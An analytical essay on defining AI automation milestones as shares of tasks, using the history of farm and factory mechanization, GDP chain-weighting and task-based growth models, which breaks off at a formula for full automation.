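American consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold during the century, while output per worker rose about thirtyfold, so the industry needed more than three times as many workers. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and jobs*, argues that cloth was so expensive at first that each fall in price led to a proportionally larger rise in sales. Later, most people had about as much cloth as they wanted, and further price cuts no longer created enough demand to replace the lost jobs. Production jobs in the main American cloth-weaving industry fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of foreign competition. Bessen finds the same rise and fall in employment in steel and car making.

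The new jobs did not protect the people who had worked under the old method. In 1820, Britain still had twice as many handloom weavers as cotton factory workers, according to the Stone Center (2026), a research centre at MIT. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that handloom weavers' real wages had fallen by more than half since 1806.

Factory weaving jobs grew while machines took over most of the weaver's original tasks, so rising employment is as poor a guide to automation as farming's falling share.

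### From half of the tasks to most of them

A mechanized share of half does not show that machines did most of the manufacturing work of 1800 by the end of the nineteenth century. Weighting tasks by the time they took by hand raises the share slightly. Hand workers had spent 60% of their time on tasks that matched factory tasks one to one, and factories used power for 48% of those tasks. They had spent another 37% on tasks that factories split, merged or rearranged, where the mechanized share was between 74% and 88%. If mechanized tasks had taken as long by hand as other tasks of the same kind, about 58% of the old labour time had gone into work that now used power. This is only a slight majority, and it comes from unusually advanced factories.

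Atack and colleagues estimate that establishments using power produced about 94% of American manufacturing output by value in 1904, compared with almost none in 1800. This is much higher than the task-based figure, but it includes all of an establishment's output even if the establishment had one steam-driven machine and dozens of people working by hand.

The best evidence that most of the work has been automated comes from the twentieth century. Output per hour in American cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold between 1810 and 2011, according to Bessen, and in steel it rose more than 100-fold between 1860 and 2011. These increases limit how much of the old work people can still be doing without powered machines. Suppose workers had become ten times as fast at unpowered work, far more than the roughly threefold gain in the survey's unpowered steps. Doing 2% of the cotton work of 1810 without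 powered machines would then take 0.2% of the original labour per unit, but the whole industry used less than 0.13% in 2011, so the share must be below 2%. The same reasoning puts the limit for steel at 10% of the work of 1860.

Some of the labour may have moved to suppliers, as it did with shoemakers' lasts. Cotton is also an extreme case. Its output per hour rose 800-fold while income per person rose only about thirtyfold, so many other industries must have changed less. It is still reasonable to conclude that powered machines now do most of the manufacturing work of 1800, if machines with operators count.

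If machines with operators don't count, automated farm work makes up roughly 30% of all work in 1800, and manufacturing cannot raise the automated share to half. Non-farm work, including trade, building and domestic service, was only about 26% of the total, so machines would have to do about three-quarters of it with nobody taking part. The factory records don't support a share that high, since workers fed the trimming machines and watched the looms.

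## Why a milestone stated as a share of tasks needs a base year

Suppose machines do 97% of the tasks in farming, 95% in manufacturing and 30% in services, and each sector is weighted by the number of people who work in it. With the same machines in use, the automated share of the economy's tasks can be 87% or 38%, depending on which year's employment supplies the weights.

| | Tasks that machines do | 1800-style weight | Modern weight |
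|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 97% | 75% | 2% |
| Manufacturing | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Services | 30% | 15% | 88% |
| Automated share of the whole economy | | 87% | 38% |

With the 1800-style weights, farming alone contributes 73 of the 87 percentage points (0.75 × 97). With the modern weights, it contributes only 2 of the 38, and the total depends mostly on services, where people still do most of the work. Both totals are correct, but the 87% measures how much of the old economy's work machines now do, while the 38% measures how far automation has gone in the sectors where people work now.

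Even the 38% figure mixes old and new, because it updates the sector weights but keeps the old tasks within each sector. Farming is 97% automated if its tasks are reaping with a cradle and threshing with a flail. But people on a modern farm spend their time driving, repairing machines and ordering supplies, and if those were the tasks counted, farming's automated share would be zero.

### The two extremes

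The zero follows from the formula for the automated share. If the weights are the hours people spend on each task today, only tasks that people still do have a positive weight. The value of aᵢ is 0 for all of those tasks, so the total is zero however many machines there are. The same calculation would have given zero in 1800 and in 1900.

An old enough base year makes the automated share high. If the list of tasks comes from a year when nearly everyone farmed, spun yarn and carried water, machines in rich countries now do almost all of the work on it. The automated share therefore tends to rise with the time between the base year and the measurement, even if the pace of automation never changes.

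The zero applies only to tasks that machines have already taken over. The share of today's tasks that AI could do can be above zero, because firms take time to hand work over. For example, if AI could do 30% of the work that people do this year, that 30% is a backlog of feasible automation, which can shrink if firms catch up, even if AI is as capable as before.

A milestone of 100% automation avoids the problem of how to weight tasks, because if machines do every task on the list, the share is 100% under any weights. The milestone still needs a dated list. Weights matter even for a share just below 100%, because the few tasks remaining on an old list can later take up most of people's time.

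### Shares without a time window

Suppose that 2% of the tasks still done by people pass to machines each year. The automated share of the original list after t years is

share = 1 − (1 − 0.02)ᵗ

| Years since the base year | Automated share of the base-year list |
|---|---|
| 11 | 20% |
| 35 | 50% |
| 115 | 90% |
| 226 (from 1800 to 2026) | 99% |

The 2% is a round number chosen for illustration, and estimates of the actual rate come from growth accounting. At this constant rate, a forecaster who listed tasks in 1900 would see machines take over a fifth of them by 1911. Another who made a list in 2020 would see the same by 2031. Every generation would reach its own 20% milestone, and a few decades later its own 50% milestone, with no unusual change in the pace of automation or growth.

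A share without a time window therefore can't distinguish a break with the past from business as usual. With a window, it implies a rate. If machines take over a share s of the list in T years, the average annual rate is

rate = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/T)

An economy could automate "half of all tasks" on the list in fifty years at a rate of about 1.4% a year, which is slower than the illustrative 2%, or in five years at about 13% a year, which is more than six times the illustrative rate.

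### The same problem in measuring output

Economists have long had this difficulty with measures of output. To combine different goods in one total, they multiply each quantity by a price, so prices do the job that weights do in an automated share. Steindel, in *Chain-weighting*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes an imaginary economy that makes only potato chips and computers:

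| | 1977 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Bags of potato chips | 10,000 at $2.00 | 13,000 at $3.50 |
| Computers | 1 at $10,000 | 8 at $1,250 |

At 1977 prices, output rises from $30,000 to $106,000, or by 253%. At 1992 prices, it rises from $36,250 to $55,500, or by 53%. The quantities are the same in both calculations. In general, with p for prices, q for quantities, 0 for the early year and 1 for the late year, the two growth figures are

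growth at early prices = Σ p₀q₁ / Σ p₀q₀ − 1

growth at late prices = Σ p₁q₁ / Σ p₁q₀ − 1

Measured growth is usually faster at early prices because people buy more of the things that become cheaper. In the example, early prices value each of the eight computers of 1992 at $10,000, eight times its 1992 price. Economists call this the Gerschenkron effect, after the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. *A Critique of CIA Estimates of Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective* (Dikhanov, 1999) reports his calculation that American machinery output rose more than fifteenfold between 1899 and 1939 at 1899 prices, but only about twofold at 1939 prices. These are growth rates of 7.1% and 1.7% a year.

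An automated share behaves similarly. When machines take over a task, people spend less time on it, so its weight in later lists falls, just as the computer's price fell. Early weights therefore give a higher automated share than late weights do. The pattern usually holds for output, but Landefeld and Parker (1997), in *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*, point out that prices and quantities sometimes rise together, as they did for some kinds of output during the Korean War build-up. Fewer exceptions are possible for automated shares weighted by human hours, because a task that machines have taken over completely has no human hours left.

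### Why chain weighting does not settle the matter

The United States changed its output statistics in 1996 to deal with this problem. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, had valued each year's output at the prices of a single base year, most recently 1987. Computer prices were falling so fast that the choice of base year noticeably affected measured growth, and each new base year changed the growth rates for past years. Steindel reports that moving the base year from 1982 to 1987 had lowered average measured growth for 1982–88 by 0.3 percentage points.

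Under the new method, called chain weighting, the bureau calculates each year's growth twice, once at the previous year's prices and once at the current year's. It combines the two with a geometric mean:

growth factor for the year = √(factor at last year's prices × factor at this year's prices)

The bureau then multiplies the annual factors together to measure growth over longer periods without using any price far from its own year. A simplified version of this method gives growth of 108% for the economy of potato chips and computers, between the extremes of 53% and 253%.

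The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Survey of Current Business* (1996) raised estimated output growth for 1959–94 by 0.2 percentage points to an average of 3.2% a year, and lowered it for 1987–94 by 0.1 points to 2.3%. These revisions reflect chain weighting as well as other changes to the accounts, such as a new treatment of government investment. The *Survey of Current Business* (1997) made a larger revision for 1929–58, from 2.8% to 3.4% a year, largely because of chain weighting. Over 29 years, output grows 2.2-fold at the lower rate and 2.6-fold at the higher one.

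Comparisons that change only the method show bigger differences over short periods. For the first quarter of 1995, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Survey of Current Business* reported growth of 2.7% with fixed 1987 prices and 1.7% with chain weights. For manufacturing between 1977 and 1987, the San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* reported growth of 1.7% a year with fixed 1987 prices but 2.7% with chain weights.

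A chained automated share is easy to define. For each year, take the share of people's current work that passes to machines, δₜ, and multiply together the shares that remain:

chained share = 1 − (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)…(1 − δₜ)

A chained share may not be the share of any set of tasks that someone could write down and check. Suppose people spend 50 hours threshing and 50 hours teaching. Machines take over the threshing, and the people who did it spend the 50 hours on bookkeeping instead. Then machines take over the bookkeeping. Each time, machines have taken over half of people's current work, so the chained share is 75%. But machines do only half of the original list, two of the three tasks on the combined list, and none of the tasks people still do.

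Gerschenkron similarly objected to averaging early and late weights. The geometric mean of 1,542 and 198, the two index values for machinery output in 1939, is about 553. He thought this average concealed a real difference between two price systems, and Dikhanov quotes him as finding "nothing meaningful" in it. Chaining over short steps is better than averaging across forty years because prices usually change little from one year to the next, but it still works better for growth rates than for levels. Landefeld and Parker warn that the components of GDP in chained dollars don't add up to the total in years far from the base year. To analyse the mid-1950s, they recalculated the components with a base in that period.

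Chain weighting is harder to use for milestones than for output statistics, because the weights for later years don't exist when the milestone is set. A statistician measuring last year's growth already has last year's prices, but a forecaster deciding in 2026 what will count as "half of all tasks" in 2040 doesn't know what people will be doing in the 2030s. A fixed list can be published in advance. Chain weighting is more useful for the annual rate δₜ, which needs only the current list and would show directly whether automation had sped up.

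### Which current milestones name a base year

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), the summary of the long takeoff report, gives one of the most carefully specified milestones stated as a share of tasks. It is the point at which AI could readily automate "20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by 2020 economic value)". Cognitive tasks include the thinking in physical jobs, such as a plumber interpreting what the pipes look like.

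Davidson calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary but gives reasons for avoiding lower and higher figures. AI might reach 5% through a few isolated successes, such as automating driving, and by 50% it might already be having a transformative effect. In a footnote, Davidson admits that the share of tasks AI can perform will be hard to measure, that the cost at which AI does a task matters, and that the economy has no fixed set of tasks because new ones keep appearing. Naming 2020 as the base year fixes the weights, but the footnote doesn't explain how to count work that did not exist in 2020.

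The weights also vary between versions. Davidson's forum post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, uses economic value in 2022, while *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical account of the same model, weights tasks by their share of output in 2020. The two-year difference hardly mattered at the time, since Davidson thought AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. The choice between wages and output could matter more, because a task that requires costly equipment may account for a much larger share of output than of wages.

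Davidson estimates that AI at the 20% milestone could readily add about $10 trillion a year to world output. World output was about $100 trillion, roughly half of it paid for labour, and 20% of that half is $10 trillion. This addition would raise annual growth by slightly less than one percentage point if spread over eleven years, or by ten points if it came in a single year.

Davidson's main forecast avoids this ambiguity because it is about how long automation takes. The median estimate is that AI would take about three years to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks. If 2% of the remaining tasks were automated each year, going from 20% to 99% would take about 217 years, and the economy would never quite reach 100%. Davidson's argument therefore depends mainly on the speed, and the 20% is only the starting point for measuring it.

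In the forum post, Davidson suggests that machines may already have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, using methods that came nowhere near automating all of them. AI might automate 20% of the tasks of 2020 with similarly limited methods. If that took many decades, Davidson writes, it might feel like "progress as normal". The 80% is a guess, but the reasoning does not depend on the exact figure.

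Company statements are much less specific. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) collects several definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with broadly human-level abilities. OpenAI defines it as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Google DeepMind defines it as AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft describes a common view of AGI as AI that can match people at all tasks. None of these definitions, as quoted, includes a base year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that OpenAI's wording also does not make clear which tasks count or what "most" means.

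Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers to define transformative AI as AI that passes what he calls the Economic Turing Test for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs. This definition specifies how to weight jobs but not which year's wages to use. The year matters because a job that AI has taken over completely no longer pays anyone. If the weights were current wages, that job would drop out of the total, and some of the progress towards 50% would no longer count.

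### Old weights or new ones

An online exchange about OpenAI's definition shows why people disagree over the right base year. In *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, ParrotRobot (2025) observes that more than half of people in England once worked in farming. Yet it would make no sense to say that farm machines now outperform people at most economically valuable work, since they clearly don't produce half of current economic value. ParrotRobot would therefore apply the definition after the economy has adjusted. AI would have to earn more than half of GDP, and human labour far less than half. This measure counts payments to machines as well as people, so it isn't zero by definition.

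Another user, robo, replied with an example. Suppose someone in 1800 wanted to know how important mechanized farm equipment would be and could ask people in 2025 what share of their economy it made up. The share would be tiny, as it would be for top hats, so the person would wrongly conclude that neither invention mattered much. Robo would instead use the weights from the time of the question, which here is 1800.

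ParrotRobot answered that, under old weights, ordinary software could also meet the milestone by gradually taking over half of today's tasks during fifty years of normal growth, though nobody living through it would feel that AGI had arrived.

Both have a good point, but ParrotRobot's objection is about speed. Automating half of the tasks in fifty years is the 1.4% annual rate calculated earlier, and a deadline of five or ten years would exclude it without changing the weights. Robo's objection is harder to answer, because late weights would make almost any successful technology look small once its product had become cheap. Davidson expects the same with AI, with the share of GDP paid for automated tasks falling after their automation. Fixed weights and a time window are the better combination for a forecast of AI's effect on today's economy.

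### Milestones that depend less on weights

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey conducted in April and May 2026, used a much stricter definition of AGI. Under this definition, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The benchmark is performance in 2025, and running the system may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

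The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the survey's panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median for superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, was 2047.

The words "every occupation" remove most of the weighting problem, because AI could not reach this milestone by doing all the work of one very large occupation. In 1800, machines could have come close to a milestone stated as a share of all tasks by doing only the farming. Weights still matter inside each job, since the definition does not specify whether 90% of tasks means 90% of the items on a list, of the hours or of the value. The base year fixes how well people performed in 2025 but leaves some doubt about how to treat occupations that appear later.

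The cost limit makes this a milestone about capability. A firm would often have no reason to automate work at five times the cost of a person, so years could pass between reaching the milestone and any large change in employment.

A milestone can also be defined without a share of tasks. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses an "Automated Coder", an AI capable enough that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition needs no list of tasks or weights because it depends on what the company would choose. But companies would rarely face this choice, so someone would have to judge what they would do.

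### Would machines have reached the same milestones for the work of 1800?

One way to check a milestone is to ask whether its equivalent for 1800 would have been reached by 1900 or 1950. American growth did not explode in this period, so a milestone the country had reached by then is compatible with ordinary growth. The figures below cover all work instead of only cognitive work, because the historical records don't separate the thinking in farm labour from the physical effort. The figures count machines with operators unless stated otherwise.

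To reach Davidson's 20%, machines needed to take over only about 27% of farm work, since 27% of farming's 74.4% share is 20% of the total. Parker and Klein's figures imply that faster work alone had cut the hours needed for a bushel of wheat by 59% by 1907–11. If hours across all farming had fallen by half as much, or about 30%, the country would have passed 20% by about 1910, even without counting factories.

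Automating half of the work of 1800 would have required automating about 67% of farm work. By 1900, labour time had fallen 73% per acre of wheat but only 57% per bushel of corn and 53% per bale of cotton, so the United States had probably not reached the halfway mark by then. By the early 1950s, the reductions were 92% for wheat, 90% for corn and 82% for cotton. Higher yields explain part of the change for corn and cotton, but the country had probably reached the halfway mark by 1950 or soon after.

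If "autonomous" in OpenAI's definition excludes machines with operators, machines have probably not taken over most of the work of 1800 even today. Mann's milestone is about jobs, which is stricter still if a machine must do a whole job. Enslaved people received no wages, so weighting the work of 1800 by pay would count their labour as nothing unless someone assigned it a value.

Machines in 1950 would have fallen far short of the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone. The non-physical occupations of 1800 included teaching, law and clerical work, and no machine in 1950 could do nine-tenths of a teacher's or a lawyer's work. Farms would also have failed a version of the Automated Coder test. A farmer in 1950 who had to give up either every machine or every person, including the farmer, would have kept the people, because they could still harvest some wheat by hand and a combine couldn't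 harvest any without a driver.

| Milestone | Base year named | 1800 equivalent by 1900? | By 1950? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: 20% of cognitive tasks | 2020, or 2022 in the forum post | Probably, or within ten years | Yes |
| OpenAI: most economically valuable work | None | Probably not | Probably, but not if machines must work alone |
| Mann: 50% of money-weighted jobs | None | No | No, if a machine must do the whole job |
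| Forecasting Research Institute: 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation | 2025, for performance | No | No |
| AI Futures Project: Automated Coder | None needed | No | No |

These dates would be earlier for milestones based on what machines could do, since farms adopted the reaper and the combine decades after their invention. How much earlier depends on how the milestone defines "could". Davidson's "readily" requires adoption to be profitable and quick, so it would probably exclude the first combine.

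A "yes" in the table shows that a milestone can be reached without explosive growth. A "no" is weaker evidence because it means the milestone has no historical example, so the record since 1800 cannot show what would happen if AI reached it.

### What a usable definition must state

Many disagreements about whether AI has reached a milestone come from details that the definition leaves out. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, gives the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" as an example. It leaves open which humans, which tasks and what conditions of access and effort. For a milestone stated as a share of tasks, a usable definition has to specify:

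- the list of tasks, including whether it covers physical and unpaid work
- the base year of the list and of the weights
- whether the weights are hours, pay or output
- whether machines must already do the tasks or only be able to, and whether a machine with an operator counts
- the standard of performance and the highest acceptable cost
- how to count tasks that machines already did in the base year, and tasks that people later stop doing altogether
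- the country or region
- the dates between which the change must happen

For example, a milestone could be that between 2026 and 2031, AI takes over from people the tasks that took up 20% of paid working hours in the United States in 2025, and does them with no person taking part. This implies a rate of about 4.4% a year, more than twice the illustrative 2%. The milestone would still need a rule for performance and cost, but anyone could see how much faster than normal the automation was meant to be.

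A frozen task list gradually stops describing what people do. Fixed-price measures of output have a similar problem. Cahill (2003), in *Teaching Chain-Weight Real GDP Measures*, found that a measure using 1996 prices was off by about 10% of GDP in the late 1960s, nearly thirty years from its base year. A task list could age much faster if AI automated work quickly. If 2% of the remaining tasks became obsolete each year, half of the list would be obsolete after 35 years, but at 13% a year this would take only five. New tasks would make the list even less representative. The list would therefore need updating soonest when AI was automating work quickly, which is what the milestone was meant to detect.

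It is also hard to measure automation against an old list of tasks. In the 1890s, the Department of Labor's agents often couldn't find a shop that still did the work by hand, and a forecaster checking a 2025 standard in 2045 may struggle to find people who still do the work unaided. Recording how long the tasks take now, and how well people do them, would make the comparison possible.

Updating the list of tasks, however, can move a milestone closer or further away even when AI hasn't changed. Aguilera Briones proposes that any public definition of AGI come with an account of who wrote it, who benefits from it and who may revise it. This is especially important when a contract or regulation depends on the result. Whoever updates the list should also calculate the automated share on both the old and the new list for the same year, so readers can tell how much of the change comes from the new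 list.

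## What economic theory says about automating most, but not all, tasks

Machines can take over nearly all of an economy's original tasks without growth speeding up, as long as every task is essential and machines take over the rest gradually. Economists show this with task models, in which output depends on many tasks and either people or machines can do each one. The same models can produce explosive growth if machines take over tasks very quickly or take over all of them.

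### The first task model and its flaw

The economist Joseph Zeira published a simple task model in 1998. It multiplies together the amounts done of every task:

Y = A · X₁^α₁ · X₂^α₂ · … · Xₙ^αₙ

Y is total output, A is the general level of technology, and Xᵢ is the amount done of task i. The exponents give the importance of each task and add up to one. At first, one worker does one unit of a task. Once someone has found a way to automate it, one unit of capital does it instead. If the economy spreads its workers and machines across the tasks in the best way, the formula shortens, apart from a constant, to

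Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour and α is the combined weight of the automated tasks. In the long run, output per worker grows at a rate of g / (1 − α), where g is the growth rate of A. Dividing by 1 − α allows for a feedback: better technology raises output, some of the extra output pays for more machines, and the machines raise output again.

If technology improves by 1% a year, growth is 1.5% when machines do a third of the work, 3% when they do two-thirds and 10% when they do nine-tenths. Two centuries of mechanization should therefore have raised growth a lot. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, point out that this doesn't fit the record, because American growth and the share of income going to owners of capital were both fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

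In Zeira's formula, plentiful tasks make up for scarce ones too easily. If threshing has a weight of 10%, a thousandfold increase in threshing would double the output of the whole economy, and a millionfold increase would quadruple it, even if farmers grew no more wheat to thresh.

### Weak links and the elasticity of substitution

An assembly line is the opposite extreme. If half of its stations become extremely fast and the other half keep their old pace, finished goods come off the line no faster. Clancy uses this comparison to explain why very fast machines may add little to growth while people still do some of the work.

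The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures where an economy lies between such extremes. It says how easily more of one task's output makes up for less of another's. The assembly line has an elasticity of zero, and Zeira's formula has an elasticity of one. Aghion and colleagues keep Zeira's tasks but set the elasticity below one:

Y = A · (∫ Xᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The integral adds up the contributions of all the tasks, which are numbered along a line from 0 to 1. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so a large Xᵢ adds almost nothing to the sum. With σ at one half, for example, ρ is −1, and a task with an output of 1,000 contributes 1/1,000. The sum therefore depends mostly on the tasks with the least output. Economists call these tasks weak links because they limit total output however productive the others become.

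An economy with only two equally important tasks shows how much the elasticity matters. Both tasks start with an output of one, and so does the economy. Then machines increase one task's output while the other's output stays the same.

| Elasticity | Total output if one task rises tenfold | Total output if that task becomes unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (assembly line) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
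| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 1 (Zeira) | 3.2 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, automating some but not all of them can raise total output only up to a limit. At an elasticity of 0.3, a tenfold increase in the output of the automated tasks already brings total output very close to that limit.

### How much output rises when machines take over a share of the tasks

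The two-task example leaves out the workers whose tasks the machines take over. If those workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises by much more than in the example.

Suppose people do every task at first, with L workers spread evenly over the tasks. Machines then take over a share x of the tasks, and the workers who did them move evenly to the remaining tasks. Each remaining task now has L / (1 − x) workers, so automating half of the tasks doubles the number of workers on each of the others.

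The gain is smallest when machines do only as much of each automated task as people, now spread over fewer tasks, do of each remaining one. If a share x of tasks is automated, the output of every task then rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − x), and so does total output. Davidson treats this as a minimum, reasoning that machines would not have replaced people if they did less.

The largest gain comes when machines do an unlimited amount of their tasks. With ρ negative, those tasks drop out of the sum, leaving only the tasks that people do:

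Y = A · [(1 − x) · (L / (1 − x))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = A · L · (1 / (1 − x))^(1/(1 − σ))

Output was A · L before, so the gain lies between these limits:

1 / (1 − x) ≤ gain ≤ (1 / (1 − x))^(1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks automated | Minimum gain | Maximum at σ = 0.3 | Maximum at σ = 0.5 | Maximum at σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times | 8 times |
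| 75% | 4 times | 7 times | 16 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

Davidson's best guess for the elasticity is two-thirds, which makes the exponent 3. Automating 90% of tasks then multiplies output by between 10 and 1,000. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which gives a range of 10 to 27. Erdil and Besiroglu reach the 100-fold figure with an elasticity of one half.

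The maximum is much harder to reach when the elasticity is high. Suppose machines have taken over 90% of tasks and do ten times as much of each as people do of each remaining task. At an elasticity of 0.3, output rises 26-fold, which is almost the maximum. At two-thirds, it rises 68-fold, far below the maximum of 1,000-fold. Even if machines did a thousand times as much of each task, output at an elasticity of two-thirds would rise only about 600-fold.

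In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu says that automation could raise output 10 to 100 times even if AI could never do 25% of tasks. With 75% of tasks automated and an elasticity of 0.3, output could rise at most sevenfold. A tenfold rise would require an elasticity of at least 0.4 and nearly unlimited machines.

The simple model also assumes that only labour limits the remaining work. Davidson's full model adds tasks that only equipment and buildings can do. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI doing every cognitive task would raise world output only about sixfold if the stock of equipment did not grow. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that, even with full automation, output could rise at most tenfold if AI only ever added nine times as much input to each task as people supply now.

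### Why the time taken matters

Economists distinguish a level effect, a one-off rise in output, from a growth effect, a lasting rise in the growth rate. The gains in the table are level effects, so they raise growth only while they are under way. A gain of a given size raises growth more if it happens over fewer years.

| Total gain | Spread over 10 years | Over 25 years | Over 50 years | Over 200 years |
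|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 26% a year | 9.6% | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| 27 times | 39% a year | 14% | 6.8% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 times | 100% a year | 32% | 15% | 3.5% |

If machines took over 90% of the work of 1800 in two centuries, and the elasticity was 0.3, this would account for growth of 1.2% to 1.7% a year, which is less than the roughly 2% that the United States experienced. So the claim that machines do most of the old work is compatible with the claim that growth did not explode.

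The same change would have caused explosive growth if it had happened fast enough. For growth to reach 20% a year, a tenfold gain would have to arrive within about 13 years, a 27-fold gain within 18 years and a 1,000-fold gain within 38 years. Partial automation can therefore cause a period of explosive growth, which must end once the gain is complete. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument weaker than their others, partly because they cannot rule out that automation would take much longer.

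### Why Jones and Tonetti find a gain of only 18%

In one of Jones and Tonetti's calculations, infinitely productive machines take over a third of the economy's work, and output rises by only 18%. They start from the share of GDP that goes to labour, about two-thirds, and suppose that machines could do half of that work. Their formula is

gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of GDP that pays for the tasks in question. With s at one third and σ at 0.3, they give the answer as 1.18, although it is closer to 1.19. For software, which accounts for about 2% of GDP, unlimited productivity would add less than 1%.

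The formula for redeployed workers gives a gain of 78% for the same third of the work. This gain is larger because Jones and Tonetti's calculation assumes that nobody changes jobs, so the output of the other tasks stays the same and the people whose work was automated add nothing. The exponent for redeployed workers, 1/(1 − σ), is exactly one more than σ/(1 − σ), so moving the workers multiplies output by a further 1/(1 − x). This factor is 1.5 with a third of tasks automated. With 90% automated it is 10, which raises output to 27 times its original level instead of 2.7 times.

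Clancy considers an assembly line with half of its tasks automated. The line runs no faster if the displaced workers stay unemployed, but twice as fast if they retrain and share the remaining tasks with the other workers.

The formulas also start from different shares. Jones and Tonetti use the share of spending, while Davidson, like Erdil and Besiroglu, uses the share of tasks. The two shares are equal if people do all the work at first and every task costs the same. They differ once machines have made some tasks cheap, because those tasks can be a large share of all tasks but a small share of GDP.

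The 18% best describes the immediate effect of a sudden change, before anyone has moved to other work. Over decades, redeployment is a better assumption, since people did leave farming for factories and offices. Jones and Tonetti also allow for it when they model growth over time, and their formula for labour concentrated on fewer tasks has the larger exponent. But an accountant may need years of training to become an electrician, and some people would never make the change, so the gain after ten years could be well below the gain with full redeployment.

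### How steady automation can give steady growth

Even if automation raises output, growth need not speed up as machines take over more tasks. Clancy explains why, using a simplified version of Aghion and colleagues' model of research. In this version, inventing enough new technology for 2% growth requires completing every task on a long list. Each year, machines take over 1% of the tasks, which frees 1% of the workers to help with the rest. But new ideas also become harder to find, so every task takes 1% more hours than the year before. The extra workers just make up for the extra difficulty, so growth stays at 2% instead of slowing down, as it would without automation.

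The 1% has to mean 1% of the tasks that people still do. If machines took over 1% of the original list every year, the number of workers per remaining task would grow by 1% in the first year, 2% in the fifty-first and 11% in the ninety-first. Growth would therefore accelerate, and no human tasks would be left by the end of the hundredth year.

Aghion and colleagues find a similar result for the production of goods. If machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining tasks each year, and nothing else about technology changes, growth in output per worker settles at

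growth = θ / (1 − σ)

With an elasticity of 0.3, automating 1.4% of the remaining tasks each year gives 2% annual growth. After 200 years, machines do 94% of the original tasks and growth is still 2%. In Aghion and colleagues' simulation, capital's share of income settles at about a third as the automated share of tasks approaches 100%. People still earn the other two-thirds, though they do fewer and fewer kinds of work.

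This result assumes that machines can take over new tasks but can't get better at the ones they already do. Aghion and colleagues call this a shortcoming, since the tractor and the combine were large improvements on what came before. When they add steady improvements in technology and adjust the pace of automation to keep capital's share constant, growth speeds up. They get closer to the American record by alternating thirty years of automation with thirty years of none. The result also assumes that automation doesn't run too far ahead of investment. If it does, machines become the scarce input, and growth depends on how fast the economy can build them.

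The model therefore shows that growth can stay steady during large-scale automation, but not that it must. How closely the model matches actual growth depends on estimates of θ and σ from American data.

### Cost disease

Labour can keep most of the income in an almost fully automated economy because of what economists call cost disease. William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth tend to become a smaller part of the economy, while slow ones, such as many services, become a larger part. The fast industries' products get cheaper, but people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, so a growing share of spending goes to everything else.

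Suppose an economy spends equal amounts on manufactured goods and on teaching, and the elasticity of substitution between them is one half. If the output of goods rises tenfold relative to teaching, the price of goods relative to teaching falls to a hundredth of what it was. Spending on goods is then a tenth of spending on teaching, so the share of total spending that goes to goods falls from 50% to 9%.

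This also slows overall growth, which is an average of the industries' growth rates weighted by their shares of spending. If goods and teaching each account for half of spending, and their output grows by 10% and 1% a year, the economy grows by 5.5% a year. Once goods fall to 9% of spending, it grows by only 1.8%, although neither industry has slowed down. Aghion and colleagues write that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

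Automation counteracts cost disease by moving tasks out of the group with slow productivity growth. Each newly automated task raises the share of spending that goes to machines, while the falling price of older automated tasks lowers that share. If these two effects are about equally strong, capital's share of income can stay the same for a long time.

### Why automating the last tasks is different

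Each time the number of remaining human tasks halves, output at least doubles. Going from 98% to 99% automation therefore at least doubles output, just as going from zero to 50% does. But as long as people still do something essential, adding more machines eventually adds little to output, because the amount of human work is limited.

With full automation this limit disappears. Machines can do everything needed to produce output, including more machines, so output becomes proportional to capital:

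Y = B · K

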